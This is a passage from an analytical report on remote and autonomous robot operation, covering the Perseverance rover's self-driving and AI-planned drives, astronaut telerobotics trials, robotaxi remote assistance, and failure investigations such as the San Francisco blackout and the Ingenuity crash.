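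Ground tests had never triggered this deadlock. Testing covers only the orders of events that happen to occur, and a hundred test runs will miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time. In 1997, NASA researchers had found a very similar error in another part of the executive by model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of events in a simplified version of a program.

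The experiment showed that a program could plan a real probe's work and respond to simulated faults, but it lasted only days, and the ground team could take back control. Perseverance has used an onboard planner for much longer. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that until October 2023, the rover carried out its activities at times people on Earth had set in advance. The new planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes. For example, if an activity scheduled for two hours ends after 90 minutes, the rover can start the next one early.

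Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. People still choose the activities, but the rover no longer needs a reply from Earth to adjust its timetable.

### Astronauts commanding robots on the ground

Bringing the operator closer also reduces delay. An astronaut in orbit around Mars could control a robot on the surface with a delay of around a second or less, instead of many minutes. Space agencies have tested this idea by having astronauts on the International Space Station control robots on Earth. The station is only about 400 km up, but its signals pass through relay satellites 36,000 km up. A command and its response cover that distance four times in total, which takes 0.48 seconds, and processing and ground networks add more delay.

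In 2013, NASA had astronauts on the International Space Station operate a rover in California. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut kept track of the situation more than 67% of the time, meaning that they perceived what was happening, understood it and could predict what would come next. An interactive 3D picture of the robot's state and activity helped considerably. The paper recommends designing remote operation systems for links whose delay, data rate and availability vary.

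The European Space Agency (ESA) tested more delicate work in its ANALOG-1 experiment. In November 2019, Luca Parmitano controlled a rover in a Dutch hangar that ESA had set up to resemble the Moon's surface. He drove it between sampling sites, discussed the rocks with geologists on the ground, and picked up samples with the rover's arm. The control handle let him feel the forces on the gripper in all directions.

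Panzirsch and colleagues reported in 2022 that the delay stayed between 770 and 850 ms and the link lost 1.27% of data packets. Their passivity-based controller monitored energy to keep the force feedback stable. The delay was several times longer than the 200 to 300 ms at which Chen and colleagues' joystick drivers had become slower and less accurate. Parmitano still completed the task, but he had no traffic to avoid and the rocks did not move.

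In 2022, former astronaut Thomas Reiter controlled the rover on Mount Etna from a hotel in Catania, about 23 km away, with an artificial delay of one second. The terrain, with its rough ground and changing light, was more realistic than in the earlier trial, but the test did not include that trial's weightlessness or satellite link.

With direct control, one astronaut can operate only one robot at a time. Surface Avatar, a project by DLR and ESA, lets the astronaut decide how much to delegate. An astronaut can tell a robot to fetch a sample tube and let it work out the movements, or control its arm directly. The screen shows only commands that suit the robot's current situation, so the astronaut doesn't have to search a long list.

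In July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots near Munich from the space station. The team consisted of a humanoid, ESA's rover and two four-legged robots, and its tasks included collecting sample tubes. While one robot worked on its own, Kim could attend to another.

This arrangement works only if the astronaut notices when a robot needs help. A trial with one astronaut and a few prepared tasks cannot show how often people would overlook a struggling robot or leave a robot to do a task it cannot do. Technicians on Earth can also walk over to a robot that falls, which nobody could do on Mars.

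### Working on the seabed from the shore

SHARC, a shared-control system from researchers including Phung, Billings and Camilli, lets people on shore use a robot arm on the seabed. Conventionally, an expert pilot on the ship steers the arm while watching live video. With SHARC, a remote user views a 3D model of the site in a virtual-reality headset and picks a target by speaking or pointing, and the arm plans and carries out the movement. The model can update slowly when bandwidth is low, because the user doesn't rely on it to steer the arm from moment to moment.

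During a 2021 expedition in the eastern Pacific, scientists with no piloting experience used SHARC from shore. The arm placed an X-ray instrument with centimetre-level precision and held it against the seabed, more than 1,000 m down, to identify the chemical elements present. The ship communicated with the shore by satellite. If the satellite was in geostationary orbit, the signal's round trip took about half a second.

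The researchers also ran controlled laboratory tests. When the picture updated less than once every ten seconds, novices using SHARC finished faster than expert pilots using a conventional controller. The result agrees with McCandlish's early observation that an operator who moves and waits can work from occasional still pictures.

In the sea trial, an optical fibre connected the vehicle to its ship, so only the satellite part of the link had limited bandwidth, and control through an acoustic modem was not tested. Sending one 1-megabyte picture every ten seconds takes 800 kbit/s, 80 times the rate of a 10 kbit/s acoustic link. A vehicle without a cable would have to send much smaller pictures, or build the 3D model itself and transmit only the changes.

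### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025 tested a way to reduce planning work on Earth. Engineers at JPL had Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, propose the waypoints along the route, which human planners usually set. The versions used could interpret images as well as text.

Claude used pictures from HiRISE, a camera in orbit around Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. According to JPL, it identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language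 for Mars rovers.

The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

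Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Human drivers planned the beginning of the second drive from pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. Elsewhere, the rover's self-driving software chose the exact path, but only within areas called "keep-in zones". An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths the software evaluated as the rover moved.

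JPL announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". This is misleading as a description of the whole process, because people supplied the background material, planned part of the second drive and adjusted Claude's route before sending it.

Claude did its planning on Earth, and the trial did not change the rover's onboard autonomy. Anthropic gives the distance to Mars as 362 million km, so a round-trip signal takes about 40 minutes. If a rock lay in its way, the rover had to rely on its existing self-driving software, as on other drives.

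According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but neither Anthropic nor JPL reports how long planning took for these two drives. Faster planning could let the team fit in more drives, though it would not shorten the signal delay.

The result also does not show how good Claude's waypoints were on their own. If a waypoint had been too close to a boulder, the engineers might have moved the waypoint, or the rover might have steered around the boulder. A HiRISE pixel covers roughly 30 cm of ground, so even a perfect reading of the orbital images would miss some obstacles. A fair comparison would have human planners and Claude plan routes across the same ground from the same images, and have other experts judge the routes without knowing who made them.

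JPL does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive by October 2026. That month, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

It is unclear whether a political dispute affected rover planning. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. NASA said it would meet the six-month deadline, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. In August, a district judge ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

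### How much a few successes prove

The ETS-VII experiment showed that force feedback can be useful even with a 7-second delay. But a few successes are weak evidence of how often a method fails. If the two Perseverance drives were independent trials, the exact form of the earlier 95% bound would still allow a failure rate of up to 78%. Twenty successful drives would lower the bound to 14%. The two drives were also only two days apart, with the same rover on similar ground, so they provide even less evidence about other terrain.

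Engineers have evidence besides these two drives, including the simulation and the rover's long experience with self-driving, so a failure rate near 78% is very unlikely for the whole system. However, most of that evidence concerns the rover and the checks on the plan, so it would not justify sending Claude's routes to Mars without review.

The teams also chose favourable conditions. DLR designed the objects in the ROTEX cell, and ESA prepared the hangar for ANALOG-1. This is sensible in a first trial because failures are easier to diagnose in a simple setting. But a robot in regular use has to work with the objects and lighting it finds. Its sensors may also fail during a task, such as when a rover is halfway down a slope, and the team can't postpone the work as it could a demonstration.

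Expert support can also hide a method's weaknesses. The scientists who used SHARC had never piloted an undersea vehicle, so the result is more convincing than it would be if SHARC's designers had been at the controls. But specialists had prepared the vehicle and were there to deal with problems. To find out whether a method works without specialists, researchers would have to count every intervention, including restarting a program or correcting a map, and report what would probably have happened without it.

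## Operating records of Mars rovers and robotaxis

Perseverance has operated on Mars since 2021, and Waymo's robotaxis provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Both mostly steer themselves. Rover planners decide where to go before a drive and see the result afterwards, while robotaxi companies keep people on call to answer questions during a trip.

### A working day on Mars

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes how the Perseverance team plans a drive. An analyst first checks the downlink, the data the rover has sent since its last drive, to see whether all six wheels are on the ground, whether a fault stopped the rover early and whether the images show hazards nearby. The analyst then decides whether the rover may continue. Rover planners build a 3D model of the ground from the newest images and usually plot up to about the first 30 m themselves.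 Beyond that, they set waypoints up to about 120 m apart, and the rover chooses its own path between them.

The planners then check the commands and send them to Mars, a step called the uplink. The rover drives unattended until it reaches its goal, finds no safe path or runs out of time. It then photographs its surroundings and transmits the images and its position, and the cycle begins again. A signal takes at most 24 minutes to reach Mars, but a planner who spots a mistake in the images usually has to wait for the next day's commands to correct it.

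Sometimes the newest images arrive too late for the planning shift. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's afternoon drifts through the planners' working hours and into their night. The team also plans on only five days a week, and Friday's plan usually covers three sols.

To keep the rover moving, the team gave it a counter that survives a computer restart and records which leg of the route it has reached. Planners can resend the old route with new waypoints at the end, and the rover resumes at the right leg. In April 2022, it covered 699.9 m this way over three sols, even though planners did not know on each planning day where the previous sol's drive had ended.

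People never see most of the images the rover uses to steer. A 200 m drive produces more than 250 megabytes of them. The team normally retrieves every fifth image pair and the last five pairs of a drive, and requests others if something looks odd. If the rover misreads the ground without visible consequence, the error can easily go unnoticed.

The rover also spends most of each sol parked. It can drive only when its motors and cameras are warm and the Sun is high enough not to shine into the cameras, and it generally has to stand still to communicate. Rankin and colleagues report that communication sessions limited 14 of the 24 drives in a month-long campaign in spring 2022, and the low Sun limited eight. Communicating with Earth therefore reduced driving time even when nobody was waiting for a reply.

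### From stereo images to a path

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, starts with a pair of images from two cameras side by side. A nearby rock appears in a different place in each image, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance to a point is

distance = f · B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 40 cm, a shift of 40 pixels means that the rock is 10 m away. An error of one pixel changes that estimate by about 26 cm. At 20 m, the same error changes it by about 1 m, so the map becomes less reliable with distance.

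JPL reports that Perseverance measures 600,000 points with every look, compared with 20 for Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover. Perseverance's software uses these points to map the ground's height and identify hazardous areas. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, the rover looks for hazards up to 15 m ahead.

According to *MLNav* (2022), AutoNav's path planner, ENav, first ranks many candidate paths by how well they lead towards the goal, which takes little computation. It then works down the list, running a much slower check on whether the rover would hit anything on each path. It stops once it has found at least one safe path and has run a preset number of checks.

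If ENav checks the first ten paths on its ranked list and only the fourth and ninth are safe, it chooses between those two and never examines the eleventh, even if that one would be better. If none of the first ten is safe, it keeps going down the list. This shortcut can slow the rover down, but ENav still checks every path before choosing it. *MLNav* proposes using machine learning to improve the ranking, so that the planner finds a good path after fewer checks.

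Older rovers typically stopped for about two minutes at each step to do such calculations. Perseverance has a second computer for images and can usually calculate while it drives. Engineers chose the gears in its wheels for climbing, and these gears now limit its top speed to 4.2 cm per second.

AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground. It can measure a boulder's height but cannot recognise soft sand, so planners have to mark possible sand traps on the map as keep-out zones. A rock's visible shape can also be misleading. In 2023, two of the rover's wheels stalled against rocks while steering, and the team concluded that most of each rock was firmly buried, with only a small part visible.

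### Finding its position without Earth

Planners draw keep-out zones on images from orbit, so the rover has to locate itself in those images. It tracks its movement by comparing successive camera images, but small errors add up. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a 655.8 m drive over three sols, during which the uncertainty in the rover's position grew from zero to 32.92 m.

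The software enlarges every keep-out zone as this uncertainty grows. If it adds the full uncertainty u to the zones on both sides of a gap of width w, the rover has

usable width = w − 2u

During the 2022 campaign, the rover had to pass between two craters after driving about 470 m under one plan. By the end of that drive, the enlarged zones would have closed any gap narrower than 66 m. They blocked the corridor between the craters, and the rover stopped after only 14 m that sol. The planners had expected this. The rover could not go on until people had sent it its position.

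Mapping specialists used to locate the Perseverance rover by matching its panoramas with images from orbit, and the exchange with Earth could take a day or more. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover can now match the images itself, finding its position to within about 25 cm in about two minutes. The team first used the method in regular operations on 2 February 2026. An uncertainty of 25 cm on each side reduces the usable width of a gap by only half a metre.

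Before using the method, the team tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on similar ground could still be as high as 1.1%. A confident but wrong match would be more dangerous than ordinary uncertainty, because the rover would remove its safety margins while its position estimate was wrong.

The calculation runs on a commercial phone processor that the rover originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers but less protected against radiation, so it repeats the calculation and a main computer checks that the results agree. During testing, the team traced a repeated discrepancy of 1 mm to about 25 damaged bits of memory. Repeating the calculation can catch computing errors like this one, but if two places look alike, the program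 may choose the wrong one every time.

JPL says the rover can now receive commands to drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. People still choose its destinations, and it still has to stop when the light is poor. In October 2026, JPL described camera glare as the next obstacle, because it forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when driving towards the Sun.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

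Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. Opportunity held the previous record for distance evaluated this way, 2.4 km over 14 years. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's total reached 45.22 km, passing Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. JPL puts AutoNav's share of that total at more than 90%.

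"Evaluated" does not always mean that AutoNav chose the path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the rover's first 30 km, up to September 2024, by driving mode.

| What the software did | Share of distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped hazards and steered around them | 75% | 92 m per hour |
| Mapped the ground but did not use the map for safety | 15% | 100 m per hour |
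| Tracked the rover's movement only | 8% | 99 m per hour |
| Used no camera images | 1% | 109 m per hour |
| Mapped hazards and stopped if one was in the way | 0.6% | 102 m per hour |

The figure of over 90% includes all three modes in which the software mapped the ground, but in the second mode the rover followed the planners' path regardless of what the map contained. Three quarters is a better estimate of how much of the distance the rover steered by itself.

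Perseverance drives only about 16% slower when it steers itself than when it drives without images. The earlier version of AutoNav on Curiosity covered about 20 m per hour, according to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. Perseverance's longest drive in one sol was 411.7 m, on 19 June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The drive lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes, which was longer than usual, and averaged 94 m per hour, which is close to the rover's normal speed.

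The share of autonomous driving also depends on the route planners choose. In the 2022 campaign, the rover drove 5,063 m in 31 sols, and its AutoNav software planned 94.8% of the driving. The destination was 2.4 km away in a straight line, but the direct route crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops where AutoNav would have performed poorly. The planners instead chose a 4.8 km route over ground better suited to AutoNav. At 200 to 250 m per sol, the longer route would take 19 to 24 sols of driving. The direct route would take 48 sols at 50 m per sol, and the planners expected the rover to cover less than that on many sols.

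The detour was sensible, but it means that 94.8% is not the share AutoNav would achieve on randomly chosen ground. In 2024, the rover entered harder terrain on its way to a target called Bright Angel. With its cautious settings, AutoNav found no way through, and people had to guide the rover manually for two months.

Comparisons with older rovers have similar problems. Opportunity's best distance over 31 sols was 1,906 m, well under half of Perseverance's. But during Perseverance's fast month, its team cut back scientific work and deleted some communication sessions to make time for driving. Curiosity has seldom used its own AutoNav, partly because its wheels are damaged. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) states that Perseverance crossed a boulder field in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have taken. This is an estimate, because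 no other rover has crossed that field.

Easier routes alone cannot explain an improvement this large. If planners had plotted every metre from images taken at the rover's last stop, with a range of 30 m, the 5,063 m would have required about 169 planning cycles, but the rover covered the distance in 24 drives.

Rankin and colleagues list all 27 planned drives, including the failures. Three drives never took place. During another, a software error restarted the rover's computer, and the rover did not drive again for five sols. The rover could stand still safely, so the error caused only a delay.

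### What a remote assistant can do

Robotaxi companies publish much less about how people assist their vehicles. Seven companies described this work in letters to Senator Markey, which were published together with Interiano's letter. At most of them, remote assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate. A Waymo assistant may check whether a cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. A Motional assistant may propose two lane changes to pass a blocked pick-up area.

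Waymo's cars also keep working on a problem while they wait for help, and the company says they solve the vast majority of problems before a person answers. After each request, the human assistant returns to a pool and may next help a different car. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

Tesla gives its staff more control. They can change a car's waypoints, move it slightly forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The car must be stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) when they take over the driving, and the software checks the quality of the connection first.

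Assuming a round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds and an operator reaction time of one second, a car going 10 mph (4.5 m per second) moves 6.3 m before it begins to brake. Waymo has a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Under the same assumptions, that car would travel 1.3 m before braking. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

### Delays and overseas staff

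The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists the delays that each company reported. The worst cases come from separate correspondence with its staff.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not given | not given | no |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | no |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | not given | no |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given | no |
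| Tesla | not given | not given | up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | not given | 2 mph tool, unused |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms | no |

Delay matters most for remote driving, but Tesla, the only company that uses it, gave no figures for its delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. This threshold does not apply to a stationary car waiting for advice.

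Markey's letter asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's input until the car acts. These times are more useful than the transmission time alone, but most of the figures in the replies cover only transmission. Waymo's "matter of seconds" covers the whole exchange, but it is an average and so gives little information about the slowest answers.

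Of the seven companies, only Waymo has assistants overseas. It reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Markey's office argues that greater distance increases the risk of delays and interruptions. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles (1,600 km) apart and have the same delay.

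Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so it would take at least 55 ms to cover the roughly 11,000 km between the Philippines and California. Distance could explain about half of the extra 100 ms, but a delay this small matters little to a car that waits seconds for advice.

Markey's objection to the assistants' qualifications is harder to dismiss, because Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and leaves collisions and other complex cases to a team in the United States. Neither Markey nor Waymo has published error rates for the two groups, so it is unknown whether the overseas assistants give worse advice.

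### How often people help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently and that the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, because cars may request help even when they could confidently continue.

Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how many requests for help people can answer per ride. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock, the company has 11,760 hours of their time per week, or about 106 seconds for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. If an average answer takes 20 seconds of an assistant's time, they can answer at most about five requests per ride. The true number may be far lower, since assistants also have idle time and other duties.

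The same figures give about 43 cars for each assistant. If every car sent one request at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes. A power cut can affect a large part of a fleet at once, as the outage in San Francisco did. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis or bring in more staff.

Some companies released figures that sound favourable but are not enough to answer Markey's question. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Without totals, these percentages are compatible with fewer interactions or many more. Suppose that 90 of 100 interactions in 2022 involved such obstacles. A fall to 6% could mean that obstacle interactions almost disappeared while the others stayed at 10, or that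 obstacle interactions stayed at 90 while the others grew to 1,410.

Waymo's safety record has a similar limitation. The company says that in its first 127 million driverless miles (204 million km), its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This comparison does not show how much the assistants contributed, because there was no comparable group of Waymo cars without them.

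Waymo logs every interaction between a remote assistant and a car, and May Mobility can replay a poorly handled session in simulation as a training exercise. An independent researcher with access to such logs could count how often advice changed a car's plan and simulate what the car would have done without the advice.

### Whether the car can reject bad advice

According to Markey's office, every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This protection is well suited to physical obstacles, which the car can detect with its own sensors at the moment it moves.

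A car's ability to reject bad advice is weaker when it has asked a person for help because it doesn't understand the scene. A lane can be physically safe to enter but illegal to use. Markey's office cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice only if it had recognised for itself that it had to stop.

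Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, but Zoox says its training meets California's requirements. An industry consortium published a guide to good practice in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD check its programme, which was found to follow the guide. The audit covered training and daily operations and included a multi-day visit to an assistance centre, but Waymo's summary does not include the rate of wrong advice.

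In late March 2026, Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He also said he was working on a bill with enforceable rules. If such rules limited only the transmission delay, a company could comply while its cars waited minutes for an available assistant. A limit on the time from request to answer would cover that wait, but it would not prevent an assistant from answering quickly but wrongly.

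## Investigations of failures

When a robot fails, investigators try to reconstruct what it measured, what people could have known in time and how the design responded. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars stalled during a power cut because too many requested assistance at once. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed after losing track of its speed, and the Japanese lunar lander Resilience after its height readings came too late.

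### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis usually detected that the lights were off. Waymo designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waits for the answer.

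Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

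Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some cars must have stopped repeatedly, since there were nearly twice as many stops as cars, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. The number of cars that blocked a crossing while waiting for an assistant is therefore unknown.

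People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

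### How a queue outgrows the link delay

Waymo told Senator Markey that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time. If each answer takes an assumed 20 seconds, together they can clear

70 / 20 = 3.5 requests per second

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If all of them asked for help at once, the last request would take 286 seconds to clear at 3.5 requests per second. Doubling the number of assistants would shorten that time by 143 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds from reducing the link's round-trip delay from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds.

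The real requests arrived over several hours. If requests come at random times and use 90% of the assistants' capacity, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of only about one second. At 110% of capacity, 0.35 more requests arrive each second than the assistants can answer. After half an hour, 630 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take three minutes to reach an assistant. A large team can therefore answer quickly until shortly before it is overloaded, so a good average response time gives little warning.

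This fits the testimony of Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars simply crossed dark intersections at first, but that their requests increasingly overloaded the assistants towards evening. The total work may have been modest. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, 70 assistants could have handled them in 33 minutes if the requests had been evenly spread and no other cars had needed help.

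Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may send its own request, so a slow answer to one car can lead to more requests from the cars behind it. Smith suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their software treats each car separately.

### Who or what failed in the blackout

At first, several experts suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks, so the cars could not reach their assistants. Smith considered this and two other explanations: the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog is more plausible than a general loss of connection, because a car without a connection could not have added to the surge in requests. But some cars may have lost their connection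 as well. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each stopped car sent its request, when the answer arrived and whether the car accepted it.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's own timeline supports that criticism, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and signals had been dark since noon.

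The design also contributed, because hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of people to answer their confirmation requests. Waymo says it introduced these requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Pausing at a crossing is a reasonable fallback for one car that gets an answer within seconds, but waiting in the road was a poor one once answers took minutes.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information so that they need to send fewer requests. If this prevented nine in ten requests in the example with 1,000 cars, the last of the remaining 100 would take 29 seconds to clear. The cars would then handle more dark crossings without an assistant's confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do this well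 enough, because assistants had confirmed some of them.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the company declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it has for its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, Texas, the problem was the assistant's answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car without passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

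The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. There was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the assistant the relevant question. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the design let the car act on that answer even though its own software had detected a possible school bus.

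Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that a slow link caused the mistake. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question to the assistant, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, so a picture half a second old would probably have shown them too. The report does not specify which images the assistant saw or how long the answer took. No public evidence shows whether a passing vehicle hid the signals, the picture was poor, or the assistant was careless.

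A calculation shows why one "No" may not be enough. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that the bus is loading students, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that students are boarding is still

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

That is a high risk to take to save a minute of waiting. If a second assistant also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.17% if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same blurred picture would probably make the same mistake. Second opinions also add work, so a company that required them for every request would overload its assistants sooner in a blackout.

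### The earlier software fault and later inquiries

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses in 2025 for a different reason. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to make room. Waymo found the fault in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The update corrected the software's priorities, so it could not prevent the wrong answer an assistant gave two months later.

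Austin's school district cited 19 incidents when it asked Waymo to stop driving while students were being picked up or dropped off. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or kept the cars away from school buses. The district's proposal would have reduced the risk without first requiring anyone to find the cause.

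The NTSB is also examining a case from 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had reviewed happened after Waymo said it had completed the software fix.

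A recall query is an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, not a finding that it failed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. So it is unclear how many of the later incidents came from wrong human answers and how many from the cars' software.

### A helicopter over smooth sand

No remote assistant could have helped Ingenuity in flight, because a signal needs several minutes to travel to Mars and back even when the planets are closest, and the helicopter's last flight, on 18 January 2024, took only 32 seconds. Ingenuity had to track its own motion. It used motion sensors to update its estimated position and speed, and a camera to correct the errors that built up, as *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow Model* (2025) explains.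 The software picked out visual features on the ground and tracked them from one picture to the next.

Without these corrections, a small error grows quickly. Suppose the helicopter's estimate of its tilt is wrong by one degree. Its rotors then push it sideways with an acceleration of

3.7 m/s² × tan 1° ≈ 0.065 m/s²

while the software calculates that it is hovering on the spot. After 12 seconds, it is moving sideways at almost 0.8 m/s.

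Engineers designed the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for at most five flights over flat, pebbly ground. By its 72nd flight, it had reached steep sand ripples with few features to track, a change much like the distribution shift that weakens learned perception. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About one second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. All four rotor blades broke, most likely because the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed and tipped abruptly, which overloaded them.

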